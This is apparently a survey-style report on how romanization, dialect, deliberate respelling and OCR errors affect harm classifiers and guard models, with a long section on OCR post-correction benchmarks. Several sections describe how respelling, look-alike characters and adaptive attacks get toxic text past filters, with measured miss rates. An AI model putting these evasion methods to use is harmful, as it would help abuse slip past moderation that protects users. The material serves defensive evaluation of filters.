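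Open guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters mostly blocked more harmless actions. The largest increase was 5.0 percentage points, for Nemotron 3.5 with Amharic requests. Only guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters missed clearly more attacks, and the worst of these caught 7.4 percentage points fewer attacks. The strongest commercial models changed by about one point at most.

A few requests accounted for most of the changed verdicts. For one request, a guard blocked 12% of the actions when the request was in English and 92% when it was in Turkish. Many of the changed verdicts came at steps where the agent had repeated the request in English in its own notes. The guards may have blocked these actions because the two languages didn't match.

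These results show that unfamiliar input can increase false alarms as well as misses, but they don't measure the effect of changing the script. Amharic was the only one of the five languages not written in Latin letters, and it also has far less training data than German or French. Demirkiran and Ernstberger say that their test can't separate the effect of script from that of limited training data.

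### Unequal errors between communities

An overall error rate can hide a large difference between groups of users. Suppose a tenth of the harmless messages on a Bangla service are romanized, and Llama Guard 3 flags messages at the rates Kabir and colleagues measured. It would flag 2.9% of all harmless messages, and more than two-thirds of those flagged would be romanized.

PolyGuard's main problem would be missing harmful messages. Abuse in romanized Bangla would be more likely to get through, and its targets are often people who also write in romanized Bangla. Lowering the flagging threshold for everyone would catch more of this abuse, but would also flag more harmless messages from people who use Bangla script. A developer can find this problem only by reporting the rates of missed harm and false flags separately for each script.

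The same problem can occur with dialects written in a single script. Hassan and Hossain's guarded chatbot wrongly refused 10 of 30 acceptable prompts in standard Bangla, but 17 of 28 in regional dialects. The dialect prompts came from a different source, so their subject matter may explain some of the gap.

The loss also varies by language. *Script Gap* (2025) tested language models on judging how urgent medical messages were. When the messages were identical apart from their script, average F1 was 5.4 points lower in Latin letters. The gap was large for Kannada and Telugu, and smaller for Hindi and Punjabi, which have more training data. On real messages, where the content also differed, some models lost 20 to 30 points of accuracy in Kannada or Telugu. The study did not test harm detection, but its results suggest that a filter tested on romanized Hindi may not work equally well in other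 Indian languages.

Keleg and colleagues recommend testing moderation systems on romanized Arabic from speakers of several dialects. A test set from Egypt alone would contain few of the spellings that Moroccans use. Egypt was also the country where the most respondents had stopped writing Arabic in Latin letters.

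## How much does deliberate respelling cost harm classifiers?

*Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos, 2020) tested a filter built on the 2018 language model BERT. The filter missed 9% of toxic Wikipedia comments in their original spelling and 39% after characters were altered in the words most associated with toxicity. Newer models have shown smaller average losses in a Chinese test, but that test used a fixed set of respellings, and real writers can keep trying new ones until one gets through.

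### Families of disguise

Writers usually disguise a word by replacing letters with similar-looking characters, breaking it up with spaces or punctuation, repeating letters, or spelling it the way it sounds. In Chinese, they can also split a character into its visible parts.

Software can search for look-alike characters, odd spacing and repeated letters. A sound-alike spelling may contain nothing unusual to search for, because it can consist entirely of ordinary words. Scanning errors that produce real words cause the same difficulty.

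### Early measurements

Hosseini and colleagues showed in 2017 that misspellings could lower Perspective's toxicity scores. Kurita and colleagues then tested how well a writer could evade a filter without seeing its scores. They used a separate public dataset of comments to find words associated with toxicity, altered those words in the test texts, and added harmless words to dilute the remaining text.

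The test texts were 64,000 Wikipedia comments and 860 tweets. The table shows the share of toxic or offensive texts that each classifier caught.

| Classifier | Wikipedia, original | Wikipedia, altered | Tweets, original | Tweets, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on whole words | 82% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| fastText | 90% | 49% | 63% | 35% |
| ELMo | 89% | 57% | 60% | 35% |
| BERT | 91% | 60% | 72% | 34% |

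All four are now outdated, so these losses don't measure how current classifiers perform. The altered characters caused nearly all of the losses. With only the harmless words added, BERT still caught 88% of the toxic Wikipedia comments and 65% of the offensive tweets.

The respelling mainly made classifiers miss harmful comments. BERT flagged fewer of the Wikipedia comments after the changes, and its F1 and recall imply that the share of flagged comments that were toxic rose slightly, from about 55% to about 59%.

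A determined writer could probably have done more damage, since the list of toxic words left out some obvious ones. Kurita and colleagues also point out that the original comments came from places without a toxicity filter, where writers had no reason to disguise their words. A filter trained on such comments has few examples of disguised spelling to learn from.

### Can people still read it?

A missed text counts as an error only if it is still harmful, and some respellings garble an insult so badly that no reader would recognise it. If a filter misses 40 of 100 altered texts, and 15 of those 40 are unreadable while the other 85 texts are readable, its real miss rate is 25 out of 85, or 29%.

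Kurita and colleagues tested whether altering comments changed how toxic people found them, using 200 Wikipedia comments, half of them toxic. Ten people rated 80 comments each, so every original and every altered version got two ratings. Nobody saw both versions of the same comment. The original got the higher average toxicity rating for 14% of comments, and the difference between versions was not statistically significant.

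This makes it unlikely that the changes removed most of the toxicity, but the check was too small to rule out a modest effect. A difference was also harder to detect because half of the comments were harmless to begin with and the test used a strict 1% significance level.

In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested readability more directly by asking two annotators to identify the originals of 572 altered Chinese characters shown without surrounding text. The annotators succeeded 99.1% of the time. Someone scrolling quickly through comments might not read the characters as easily, although the rest of the sentence would help.

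People may disagree about a text's label even when they can read it. Two annotators independently labelled the 980 texts in the same test, and their kappa was only 0.33, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They later resolved their differences, but some of a filter's apparent errors may still be cases on which reasonable people disagree.

### Respellings by real users

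A program that generates respellings can only apply the rules its designers thought of. In *NoisyHate*, Ye, Le and Lee (2025) argue that such programs miss some of the ways people respell words, and they built a dataset of respellings that users had written. They used the method from *Perturbations in the Wild*, which collects respellings from online posts. In that study, human raters found that texts with the collected respellings kept their meaning better than texts altered by an older program, and looked more like human writing.

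*NoisyHate* (2023) describes an earlier version of the dataset, which quality checks cut from 2,120 sentences to 1,707 and then to 1,339. With a threshold of 0.5, Perspective caught 81.4% of the sentences in clean spelling and 67.2% in the users' spelling. A BERT classifier caught only 55.7% of the respelled sentences.

Every sentence in the dataset is toxic, so a filter that flagged everything would score 100%. A developer who used only this test could raise a filter's score by making it more likely to flag any text with odd spelling, toxic or not.

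*Lost in Pronunciation* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by including harmless respellings. Its 500 comments with sound-alike spellings came from the Chinese platform RedNote, and three native speakers helped sort them into 250 offensive and 250 harmless ones. The harmless comments mostly contained wordplay or typing errors. The table shows results for five models, all from 2025 or earlier.

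| Model | Offensive comments missed | Harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53% | 6% |
| o3-mini | 46% | 8% |
| QwQ-32B | 43% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 42% | 15% |

The models that missed fewer offensive comments flagged more harmless ones, so some of the difference between them may come from how readily they flag any comment. The best F1 was 0.672, for o3-mini.

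Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its misses from 141 to 157. In one case, it reasoned logically from a misreading of the text and explained a disguised insult as a harmless remark about a building sheltered from the wind. Adding a phonetic transcription of each comment reduced its misses to 125.

We can't tell from these miss rates how many of the misses respelling caused, because Guo and colleagues didn't test the same comments in standard spelling. The comments may also be unusually hard to classify, since they came from a moderated platform and some had probably already got past a filter.

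### Newer models

Wang and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, on original and altered versions of the same Chinese texts. To alter the texts, a program split characters into parts or replaced those parts with similar-looking symbols, using a list of changes that people had checked for readability. On average, the alterations raised the share of harmful texts missed by 6.1 percentage points and the share of other texts wrongly flagged by 4.7 points.

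The verdicts were less stable than these averages suggest. After respelling, the models misclassified 24.3% of the texts they had originally classified correctly. Overall accuracy fell by only 5.0 points because many verdicts that had been wrong became right.

The effect also depended on which words were changed. Altering only the words that decided the label lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, compared with 2.1 points for altering only the rest of the text. Altering both lowered accuracy by 8.5 points and raised the miss rate by 12.5 points. False alarms rose by about five points whether the changes were in the deciding words or elsewhere, so the models may treat strange characters themselves as a sign of harm.

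Warning the models that a text might be disguised barely helped. In one part of the test, the warning raised the share of correct verdicts they kept on typed text by 1.0 to 1.4 percentage points.

All 12 are general models that Wang and colleagues prompted to act as moderators. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports a dedicated guard model's error rates on requests with altered capitalization, but its robustness test included no English texts.

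| Requests | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| All lower case | 4.6% | 3.3% |
| All capitals | 7.0% | 17.3% |
| Random capitals | 13.6% | 19.3% |

Random capitals tripled the guard's miss rate and multiplied its false alarms by twelve, even though its training data included over 6,000 texts written that way. The comparison is rough because, judging by the F1 scores, the mix of harmful and harmless requests differed between rows. On a standard hate speech test, disguised spelling is also the main remaining weakness of *Baszta* (2026), a Polish safety classifier.

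None of these studies tested a current guard model on respellings collected from real users, with both harmful and harmless examples. How much everyday disguised spelling weakens the newest guard models is therefore largely unmeasured.

### Fixed tests and opponents who adapt

A fixed test set gives every filter the same respelled texts, so it can be used to compare filters and to check whether an update has made one worse. If each text also has a clean version, the difference in miss rates between the two versions measures how much those particular respellings weaken the filter.

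An adaptive opponent can keep trying respellings until one gets past the filter and readers can still understand it. In a test with a fixed set of respellings, each miss is a real weakness, but a text the filter catches may still get through with a different respelling. The miss rate from such a test is therefore a minimum for what a persistent opponent could achieve on the same texts.

Respelling can be much more effective when an attacker chooses the respellings to fool a particular classifier. BERT missed 44% of the respelled sentences in the 2023 version of NoisyHate. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, an attack that chose among human-written respellings in this way succeeded about 83% of the time against BERT. The two figures come from different texts and differently trained classifiers, so tailoring the respellings to the classifier explains only part of the difference.

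The result of a test with an adaptive opponent depends on the opponent's skill and number of attempts, so two filters are comparable only if they faced equal effort. Even if an attack fails, a better opponent might succeed. Checking readability also matters more in these tests, because a program searching for anything that gets past a filter may produce text that nobody can read.

Writers can seriously weaken a filter without special access to it. Aggarwal and Zesch (2022), in *Analyzing the Real Vulnerability of Hate Speech Detection Systems*, asked people to choose which words to disguise. Disguising those words reduced detection almost as much as an attack that used full knowledge of the classifier, and far more than disguising words from a general list. People apparently have a good idea of which words get a message flagged, so a test that places respellings at random will underestimate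 the problem, even if each respelling is realistic.

Wang and colleagues warn against using their fixed test alone as evidence that a model is safe to deploy. A published test also becomes less useful if developers train on it, since a filter can learn the test's respellings without getting better at others.

### Innocent respellings

A stricter filter would catch more disguised abuse, but it would also flag more people who have harmless reasons for unusual spelling, such as masking a swear word to be polite. Among the 100 words that Kurita and colleagues found most strongly associated with toxicity, four were swear words already partly masked with asterisks. A filter that learns this association will treat self-censorship as a sign of toxicity, even when someone masks a word while quoting abuse they received.

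People also type in capitals for innocent reasons. At the rates in the table above, a service would flag 1,730 of 10,000 harmless requests typed entirely in capitals, compared with 160 if they were in ordinary type.

Dialect is another source of false alarms. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) cites earlier research in which hate speech classifiers associated features of African American English with toxicity. A filter that treats every nonstandard spelling as suspicious would add to this bias, because people often spell dialect the way they speak it. Wang and colleagues advise against blocking text merely because it looks unusual, and give dialect, mixed scripts and creative typography as harmless examples.

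A filter that recognises every respelling must still distinguish between different uses of the word. Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur and use it among themselves with pride or affection. A filter that learns to recognise a respelled slur will therefore make the same mistakes on it as on the standard spelling, such as flagging reclaimed uses as abuse.

Automated systems often disagree with members of targeted groups about how slurs are used. Chance and Chang tested eight language models and moderation systems, plus Perspective, on 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs. The posts and labels came from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), in which members of the targeted groups judged each use. Across the three slurs, the systems' agreement with the majority view, measured by kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was lowest for the slur that Black communities have reclaimed.

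WildGuard, a guard model from 2024, flagged every reclaimed use of a slur and could not usefully separate reclaimed uses from hateful ones, though its developers designed it for chatbot requests rather than social media posts. The problem is older than guard models. VentureBeat's *Researchers find machine learning models still struggle to detect hate speech* reports that Perspective classified only 54% of reclaimed slurs correctly in HateCheck, a set of test sentences from 2021.

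These errors affect people who already have trouble with moderation. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* cites research in which Black creators on TikTok had posts about Black identity hidden or removed under vague rules. Platform rules often consider the writer's intent, but detection models are mostly not designed to detect it, according to *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content*.

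Developers can test for missed harmful text and false alarms together, because a filter that catches respelled phrases by flagging everything suspicious will also flag harmless sentences. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) audited AutoMod, the moderation tool of the streaming site Twitch, using altered spellings of sensitive phrases as well as positive and neutral sentences containing such phrases.

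Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed language was not a violation to the policy of Google's guard model, ShieldGemma. The model's average score then fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. It wrongly flagged fewer reclaimed uses but became more likely to miss real abuse.

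## How does OCR correction work, and how good is it?

OCR correction repairs the text that scanning software produces, usually without going back to the page image. The best system in a 2026 competition removed more than three-quarters of the character errors in moderately noisy historical text. Weaker systems often make nearly correct pages worse.

### Choosing the most probable original

A corrector receives the observed text *x* and has to guess the intended text *s*. The natural choice is the *s* with the highest probability given *x*, which Bayes' rule expresses in terms of the noisy channel:

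p(s|x) = p(x|s) × p(s) / p(x)

The probability p(x) is the same for every candidate, so it can't affect which one wins. The corrector can leave it out and choose the *s* that maximizes

p(x|s) × p(s)

The first factor is the channel model, which researchers can estimate from confusion tables. The second is the prior, the probability of *s* before anyone looks at the scan. In the simplest correctors, the prior is the word's frequency.

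*A Data-driven Investigation of Euphemistic Language* (Park and Cordell, 2025) studies American newspapers from the 1850s and 1860s and gives "slove" as an example of how OCR might misread "slave". Suppose a corrector considers three candidates for "slove". The numbers in this table are illustrative.

| Candidate | Chance of being read as "slove" | 19th-century uses per 100,000 words | Product | Modern uses per 100,000 words | Product |
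|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| slave | 0.004 | 8 | 0.032 | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| stove | 0.002 | 3 | 0.006 | 3 | 0.006 |
| love | 0.0001 | 20 | 0.002 | 40 | 0.004 |

With nineteenth-century word frequencies, "slave" has 80% of the total, so the corrector restores it. With modern frequencies, "slave" has only 17%, and the corrector chooses "stove", which has 50%. The scan and the channel model are the same in both cases, so the prior alone determines whether the corrector restores the most telling word in the sentence. "Slave" scores higher than "stove" only if it occurs more than 1.5 times per 100,000 words.

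The prior can also make a corrector change a correct word, which is called over-correction. Suppose a newspaper printed "stave", a plank in a barrel, and the scanner read it correctly. If the chance of reading "stave" correctly is 0.9 and the word occurs 0.01 times per 100,000 words, the product is 0.009. If the chance of misreading "slave" as "stave" is 0.002 and "slave" occurs 8 times per 100,000 words, the product is 0.016. The corrector would change "stave" to "slave" because the second product is larger.

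A smaller dictionary doesn't avoid this. Hemmer and colleagues recount an old argument that, in one collection of text, leaving "coping" out of the dictionary would have exposed four misspellings of "copying" but also flagged 22 correct uses of "coping" as errors.

The prior is more helpful when it uses a word's probability given the preceding words instead of its overall frequency. For example, "slave" is far more likely than "stove" after "fugitive" in any century. But the preceding words are also the corrector's guesses, so one wrong correction can lead to another. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several versions of the sentence and choosing between them later.

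*OCR Error Correction Using Statistical Machine Translation* (2015) describes the limits of this approach on French text. A language model can use context to decide whether "celte" was originally "cette" or "celle", but it tends to favour frequent words even when they are wrong. When several words in a row are damaged, the model has little context to use.

Numbers are hard to correct because neither the dictionary nor the grammar of the sentence shows that anything is wrong when a scanner reads a price of 0.45 as 0.46. Hemmer and colleagues simulated a corrector that used the exact probability of each misreading and the exact word frequencies but ignored context. On a collection of receipts, where about a quarter of the words contained digits, it still got 8.4% of the words wrong.

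### From confusion tables to language models

Kolak and Resnik built a noisy-channel corrector for OCR in 2002. It needed only the OCR software's output, so it could work with closed commercial programs. Fonseca Cacho (2026) traces the field from there in *Rewrite, Then Veto* and cites a 2014 study of newspapers by Evershed and Fitch, which found that context mattered more than statistics on which characters OCR confuses.

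Researchers later treated correction as translation from noisy to clean text. A neural network learns p(s|x) directly from pairs of scanned and correct passages, without separate models of the channel and the prior. This lets it learn errors that span several letters or words. But a library can no longer replace the prior alone, as it could with older correctors by swapping modern word frequencies for those of 1850, because the network's information about which words are likely is spread through all its weights.

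Another approach is to find the errors first and correct only those. Fonseca Cacho cites a system of this kind by Schaefer and Neudecker that wrongly changed fewer correct characters. *Common Corpus* describes two error detectors that help its developers decide how to treat each text. OCRoscope runs a language identifier on every stretch of seven words and counts how many it can't assign to the document's main language. On a French newspaper page from 1793, it failed to recognise 41% of the stretches. OCRerrcr, which is slower, was trained on about 1,000 documents with hand-labelled errors and marks individual words that look wrong.

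The collection's corrector, OCRonos, is a version of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, trained further on scanned text in many languages. In one example, it turned "insure dand through are insurance program" into "insured, and through the insurance program". It moved a letter across a word boundary and replaced "are", a real word but the wrong one.

*Common Corpus* reports that OCRonos is usually faithful and rarely rewrites correct words. On badly damaged text, however, it can rewrite the passage into readable sentences that may not match the original page. It sometimes repeats words, but the developers can filter out the repetitions afterwards. They also trained it not to switch to another language on very noisy input, as GPT-3.5 and Claude Haiku sometimes did. The paper illustrates the tool with an example but gives no measured error rate, so it is unclear how often OCRonos changes correct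 words.

General language models were unreliable correctors at first. According to Fonseca Cacho, Boros and colleagues tested 14 models in 2024 and concluded that they were not yet effective. In 2025, Kanerva and colleagues found useful gains in English but not in Finnish. The same year, Sastre and colleagues in effect reintroduced the channel by raising the probability of text that resembled the scanned characters while their language model wrote each correction, and the model made fewer lines worse.

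### The HIPE-OCRepair competition

Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents*, compared newer systems on the same material. The competition, part of the International Conference on Document Analysis and Recognition (ICDAR), had eight test sets containing 590 scored passages from English, French and German newspapers and German books. The wider collection, including the training data, covers the 17th to the 20th century. The systems received the scanned text and details such as its language and date, but not the page image.

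The organisers removed passages with a character error rate (CER) above 15%, and the noisiest test set averages 5.7%. The results therefore provide little evidence about nearly illegible pages, like the worst of Bourne's periodicals.

The main measure is a variant of CER called the character match error rate (cMER):

cMER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / (correct characters + substitutions + deletions + insertions)

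Unlike the character error rate (CER), the character match error rate (cMER) can't exceed 100%. If a system reproduces a 100-character sentence perfectly and then adds 300 invented characters, its CER is 300% but its cMER is 75%. The scoring ignores capitals, punctuation and line breaks because the organisers wanted to measure how well people could search the corrected text.

The average error rate can fall even when a system slightly damages many passages, if it greatly improves a few others, so the organisers also calculated a preference score. Each passage counts as +1 if correction lowered its error rate, 0 if the rate stayed the same and −1 if it rose. The score is the average of these values, so a system that improved 95% of passages and damaged 5% would score 0.90.

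| System | Model | cMER | Preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BnF-Mistral, best run | Mistral Small 3 (24 billion parameters), trained on historical text and OCR correction | 0.0050 | 0.900 |
| BLOCR | DeepSeek for English, Gemma 3 for French and German, prompted only | 0.0106 | 0.703 |
| L3i | Qwen3 (14 billion parameters), trained on the competition's examples | 0.0176 | 0.359 |
| No correction | None | 0.0226 | 0 |

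The winning model cut errors from about 23 to 5 per 1,000 characters. Its developers, the French National Library and the company Mistral AI, first trained it on about 80 billion tokens of the library's pre-1900 documents and other multilingual text. They then trained it on about 10,000 correction examples, including clean passages to which they had added simulated OCR errors.

The system also checks its output for invented, missing or needlessly changed text and retries up to three times. This reduced the share of suspicious corrections from 42% to 6%. If the result differs from the scan by more than 15%, a larger model takes over. The developers report that these and other steps lowered the error rate by 27% on validation data.

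As the "slove" example suggests, the historical training probably helped by giving the model a prior from the right period, but the competition didn't separate its effect from the other steps. Training on correction examples wasn't enough by itself, because L3i did that and still finished behind BLOCR, which only prompted its models.

A fourth team, Zakaria-ENSIAS, prompted the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and didn't enter one of the German test sets. In French, it had a preference score of 0.595, although its corrections raised the error rate from 1.76% to 1.85%. It improved many more passages than it damaged, but the damage was severe enough to outweigh the improvements. For a safety filter, the damaged passages could matter more than the average.

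### Why clean text suffers most

The gains depended heavily on how noisy the text was. The best system for each test set cut the error rate from 5.46% to 0.82% on the noisiest set and from 0.40% to 0.29% on the cleanest.

A simple model explains why. Suppose a share *e* of the characters are wrong, and a corrector repairs a share *r* of those but damages a share *d* of the correct ones. The new error rate is

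e × (1 − r) + (1 − e) × d

The table uses a corrector that repairs 80% of wrong characters and damages 0.4% of correct ones.

| Error rate before | Errors left | Errors added | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00% | 0.38% | 1.38% |
| 0.4% | 0.08% | 0.40% | 0.48% |

The same corrector removes most of the errors from the noisy text but makes the nearly clean text worse, because clean text has few errors to repair and just as many correct characters to damage. At an error rate of about 0.5%, the corrector adds as many errors as it removes. Real correctors' rates of repair and damage vary, since clearer context makes some mistakes less likely, but the imbalance remains.

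Fonseca Cacho's tests on the competition data show how large the effect can be. The table lists the error rates of four models that received instructions but no further training.

| Model | Nearly clean pages | Noisiest pages | All test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.40% | 5.46% | 2.26% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 0.88% | 5.03% | 1.84% |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion | 1.48% | 5.51% | 1.58% |
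| Qwen3, 32 billion | 1.19% | 4.25% | 1.46% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 1.27% | 4.33% | 1.49% |

All four models lowered the overall error rate but more than doubled the errors on nearly clean pages. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 made 29 of the 30 nearly clean pages worse and left the other unchanged. This damage occurred despite instructions in the prompt to keep historical spelling and not to modernize or paraphrase.

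Correction can therefore improve a collection on average while making its best pages worse. An archive could avoid some of this harm by running an error detector first and leaving clean pages alone. The detector would have to distinguish an error rate of 0.4% from one of 2%, but *Common Corpus* reports that OCRoscope is less accurate on texts with few errors.

### Reverting bad edits with EditVeto

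Fonseca Cacho's own system, EditVeto, dates from November 2026 and filters edits after a corrector has made them. The idea came from a failed experiment in which Fonseca Cacho told the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 exactly where the errors were and asked it to replace each one. The error rate rose from 2.75% to 5.62%. The model often repeated the misread text, and in other cases it added words from later in the sentence.

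The error rate was lower, at 2.47%, when the model rewrote the whole passage. Reverting every edit that didn't touch a real error lowered it further, to 2.29%. Both experiments used the correct transcript to locate the errors, which a working system wouldn't have. They suggested that a model corrects best when it can see the full passage, but that a person or another system then needs to undo its unnecessary changes.

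EditVeto does this in three steps:

1. A language model rewrites the whole passage.
2. A program aligns the rewrite with the scanned text and groups neighbouring changes into blocks.
3. A small model, called the gate, estimates the probability that each block is helpful and keeps those above a threshold of about 0.5. The program restores the scanned text everywhere else.

Suppose the scanned text is "The slove shewed his pass" and the rewrite is "The slave showed his pass". A good gate would keep the change to "slave" and revert the modernized "showed", giving "The slave shewed his pass".

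The gate is a 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. Its input is the proposed change and 60 characters of scanned text on either side. Fonseca Cacho trained it on about 130,000 edits by two larger Qwen3 models, labelling an edit helpful if that edit alone would lower the passage's error rate and harmful if it would raise it.

This design limits the damage. If the gate rejects every edit, the scanned text comes back unchanged. Otherwise, the number of errors in the result can't exceed either of these totals:

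- the errors in the scanned text plus the edits separating it from the result
- the errors in the rewrite plus the edits separating it from the result

Each single-character edit can add at most one error, so the gated version can have no more errors than either text has, plus the number of edits separating it from that text. Suppose the scanned text has 20 errors and the rewrite has 10. If the gated version is 12 edits from the scanned text and 4 from the rewrite, the two limits are 32 and 14, so it has at most 14 errors. The bound doesn't guarantee an improvement over either text.

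In the first test, the gate improved all five correctors that Fonseca Cacho tried, which were the four in the table above and a version of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 trained on the competition's examples. Their overall error rates fell by 0.26 to 0.44 percentage points, and their preference scores rose by 0.15 to 0.25. On nearly clean pages, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3's error rate fell from 1.19% to 0.34%, below the uncorrected text's 0.40%.

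The gate was less reliable on one set of French newspapers, where it raised the error rate of four of the five correctors by rejecting too many good edits. This was the only test set without matching development data.

Fonseca Cacho also applied a version of the gate to the competition entries.

| Competition system | cMER before gate | cMER after gate |
|---|---|---|
| BnF-Mistral, best run | 0.0050 | 0.0065 |
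| BLOCR | 0.0106 | 0.0096 |
| L3i | 0.0176 | 0.0157 |
| Zakaria-ENSIAS (seven of eight test sets) | 0.0209 | 0.0121 |

The gate made the winning run worse because most of that run's edits were right. Suppose a gate reverts 80% of harmful edits and 10% of helpful ones. If a corrector makes 400 harmful edits and 600 helpful ones, the gate reverts 320 harmful edits and 60 helpful ones. If a better corrector makes 20 harmful edits and 980 helpful ones, the gate reverts only 16 harmful edits but 98 helpful ones. Fonseca Cacho had set the threshold using less accurate correctors and suggests adapting it to each corrector.

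Even so, the gate slightly raised the winning run's preference score, mainly by reverting edits on nearly clean pages. An archive that cares most about not damaging any page might accept the higher average error.

Later tests also suggest that this kind of gate has less to fix when the corrector is better. With a retrained gate, Fonseca Cacho combined the edits of four correctors trained on the competition's examples and reached a cMER of 0.0069 and a preference score of 0.928. Most of that gain came from training and combining the correctors, not from the gate. For a version of the newer Qwen3.8 trained on the same task, the gate lowered the error rate only from 0.72% to 0.71%, which could be chance.

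### Does a larger model correct better?

The type of training helps more than model size. In Fonseca Cacho's first test, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 trained on the competition's examples had an overall error rate of 1.40% without the gate, slightly lower than the 1.49% of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which had no such training. The gap was much wider on nearly clean pages, where the rates were 0.45% and 1.27%.

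Konstantinidis, Zahiragic and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems*, compared more recent models on Swiss newspapers. They transcribed 94 passages by hand, ran five OCR engines on them and asked language models to correct the output. The table shows the CER for three of the models.

| OCR engine | Uncorrected | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.7 Max | Qwen3 32B |
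|---|---|---|---|---|
| EasyOCR | 10.88% | 3.41% | 4.13% | 7.63% |
| Tesseract | 9.34% | 6.34% | 6.48% | 9.09% |
| Azure | 4.63% | 2.35% | 2.23% | 4.42% |
| Apple Vision | 3.66% | 2.46% | 2.72% | 4.80% |
| Google | 2.90% | 1.75% | 1.53% | 3.42% |

The strongest models lowered the character error rate (CER) for every OCR engine, and Gemini 3.1 Pro removed an average of 44.5% of the errors. But Qwen3 32B raised the CER of Apple Vision's output from 3.66% to 4.80%. Konstantinidis and colleagues attribute this increase to smaller models' tendency to add text instead of following the instruction to correct it.

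Noise also matters. Qwen3 32B lowered the CER for the three noisiest engines and raised it only for the two cleanest. Model size can't be the whole explanation either. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, also raised the CER for Apple Vision and Google, while GPT-5 and later models lowered it.

Whether correction appears to help also depends on the measure. Qwen3 32B raised the CER of Apple Vision's output but lowered the share of wrong words from 12.30% to 11.66%. It apparently repaired more words than it broke while adding extra characters. A filter that relies on whole words might benefit from this correction, provided the added text didn't cause it to misclassify the passage.

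Gómez Rey, Callejo and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources*, found that a small model did much more damage. They used the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 to correct text from 15 document samples, mostly Spanish publications about the Visigoths. Correction lowered the overall accuracy of all five extraction methods they tried. Marker, the best of the five, fell from 98.70% of characters correct to 82.82% overall, and from 99.56% to 51.66% on clean scans. A fall that large probably means whole passages went missing or the model invented text, since a few modernized spellings would have had a much smaller effect.

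The same model lowered the average error rate in Fonseca Cacho's tests, so the setup must matter as well as the model. Fonseca Cacho gave it whole passages and kept the scanned text when the output was empty or cut short, while Gómez Rey and colleagues corrected each paragraph separately. The documents and prompts also differed, so the two studies can't show which of these changes affected the results. Gómez Rey and colleagues advise testing a corrector on the material at hand before using it on a whole collection.

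If the page images still exist, running a better OCR engine on them may remove more errors than correcting the old text. In the Swiss test, Google's uncorrected output had a CER of 2.90%, while Tesseract's output still had 6.24% after the best correction. Correction is most useful for old collections that would cost too much to scan or process again.

Character error rates don't fully show whether a correction is useful. Backer and Hyman (2025) found in *Bootstrapping AI* that standard OCR measures often understate how much correction helps historical research. The measures can also understate harm. If the original word was "slave", changing "slove" to "stove" only raises the count from one wrong letter to two. But a reader could have guessed the original from "slove", whereas "stove" gives no sign of an error.

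## Does correcting the text first make filtering robust?

Correcting the text first helps a filter a great deal if the corrector has rules for the changes in the text, but very little otherwise. In a 2026 Polish test, six kinds of alteration lowered a safety classifier's macro F1 from 0.496 to 0.405 on average, and a rule-based corrector raised it to 0.473. In 2022, security specialists tried to beat an older corrector with 98 texts, and the corrector helped hate speech classifiers catch only about five more of them.

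### From raw characters to a verdict

A full correction-first pipeline has three stages. Canonicalization applies fixed rules to characters and spacing, spelling repair replaces words that look wrong, and the classifier scores the result. The example below follows a harmless sentence through the pipeline.

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Received | The l-i-b-r-a-r-y closses at nime tonight. |
| After canonicalization | The library closses at nime tonight. |
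| After spelling repair | The library closes at nine tonight. |

*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which describes a detector of AI-written text, lists a typical set of canonicalization rules. The program replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic "a", which has a different character code from the Latin one. It then simplifies quotation marks and dashes, strips accents, deletes invisible characters and collapses repeated spaces into one. These steps take almost no time, and running them twice gives the same result as running them once.

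Cleaning rules that are harmless in English can damage text in other languages. Removing accents turns the Polish word "kąt" (corner) into "kat" (executioner). Deleting invisible characters can damage Persian, which uses one inside many ordinary words, and replacing digits can damage romanized Arabic, which uses them as letters. A service therefore needs different rules for different languages and has to identify the language before it cleans the text.

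Spelling repair takes more guesswork. "Nime" could be a misspelling of "nine", "mime" or "time", so the corrector has to choose among them, as an OCR corrector does, with the same risk of changing correct words.

Developers also have to decide whether to canonicalize the classifier's training data. In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, canonicalizing incoming text was an effective defence, but canonicalizing the training text as well removed the altered examples the detector could have learned from. A harm classifier could have the same problem, because some altered text will always get past the canonicalization rules.

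### Early repair filters

The first tests of correction before a harm classifier used systems that are now outdated. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano (2018), in *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*, put a repair filter in front of Perspective. They took 24 comments that Perspective scored as toxic and generated 2,000 altered versions of each, half with moderate and half with heavy changes to the toxic words. The filter searched for approximate matches to 23 listed words and phrases and replaced each match with the standard spelling.

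| Result | Moderate changes | Heavy changes |
|---|---|---|
| Average score below 0.5 without the filter | 18 of 24 comments | 22 of 24 |
| Average score within 0.03 of the original with the filter | 21 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
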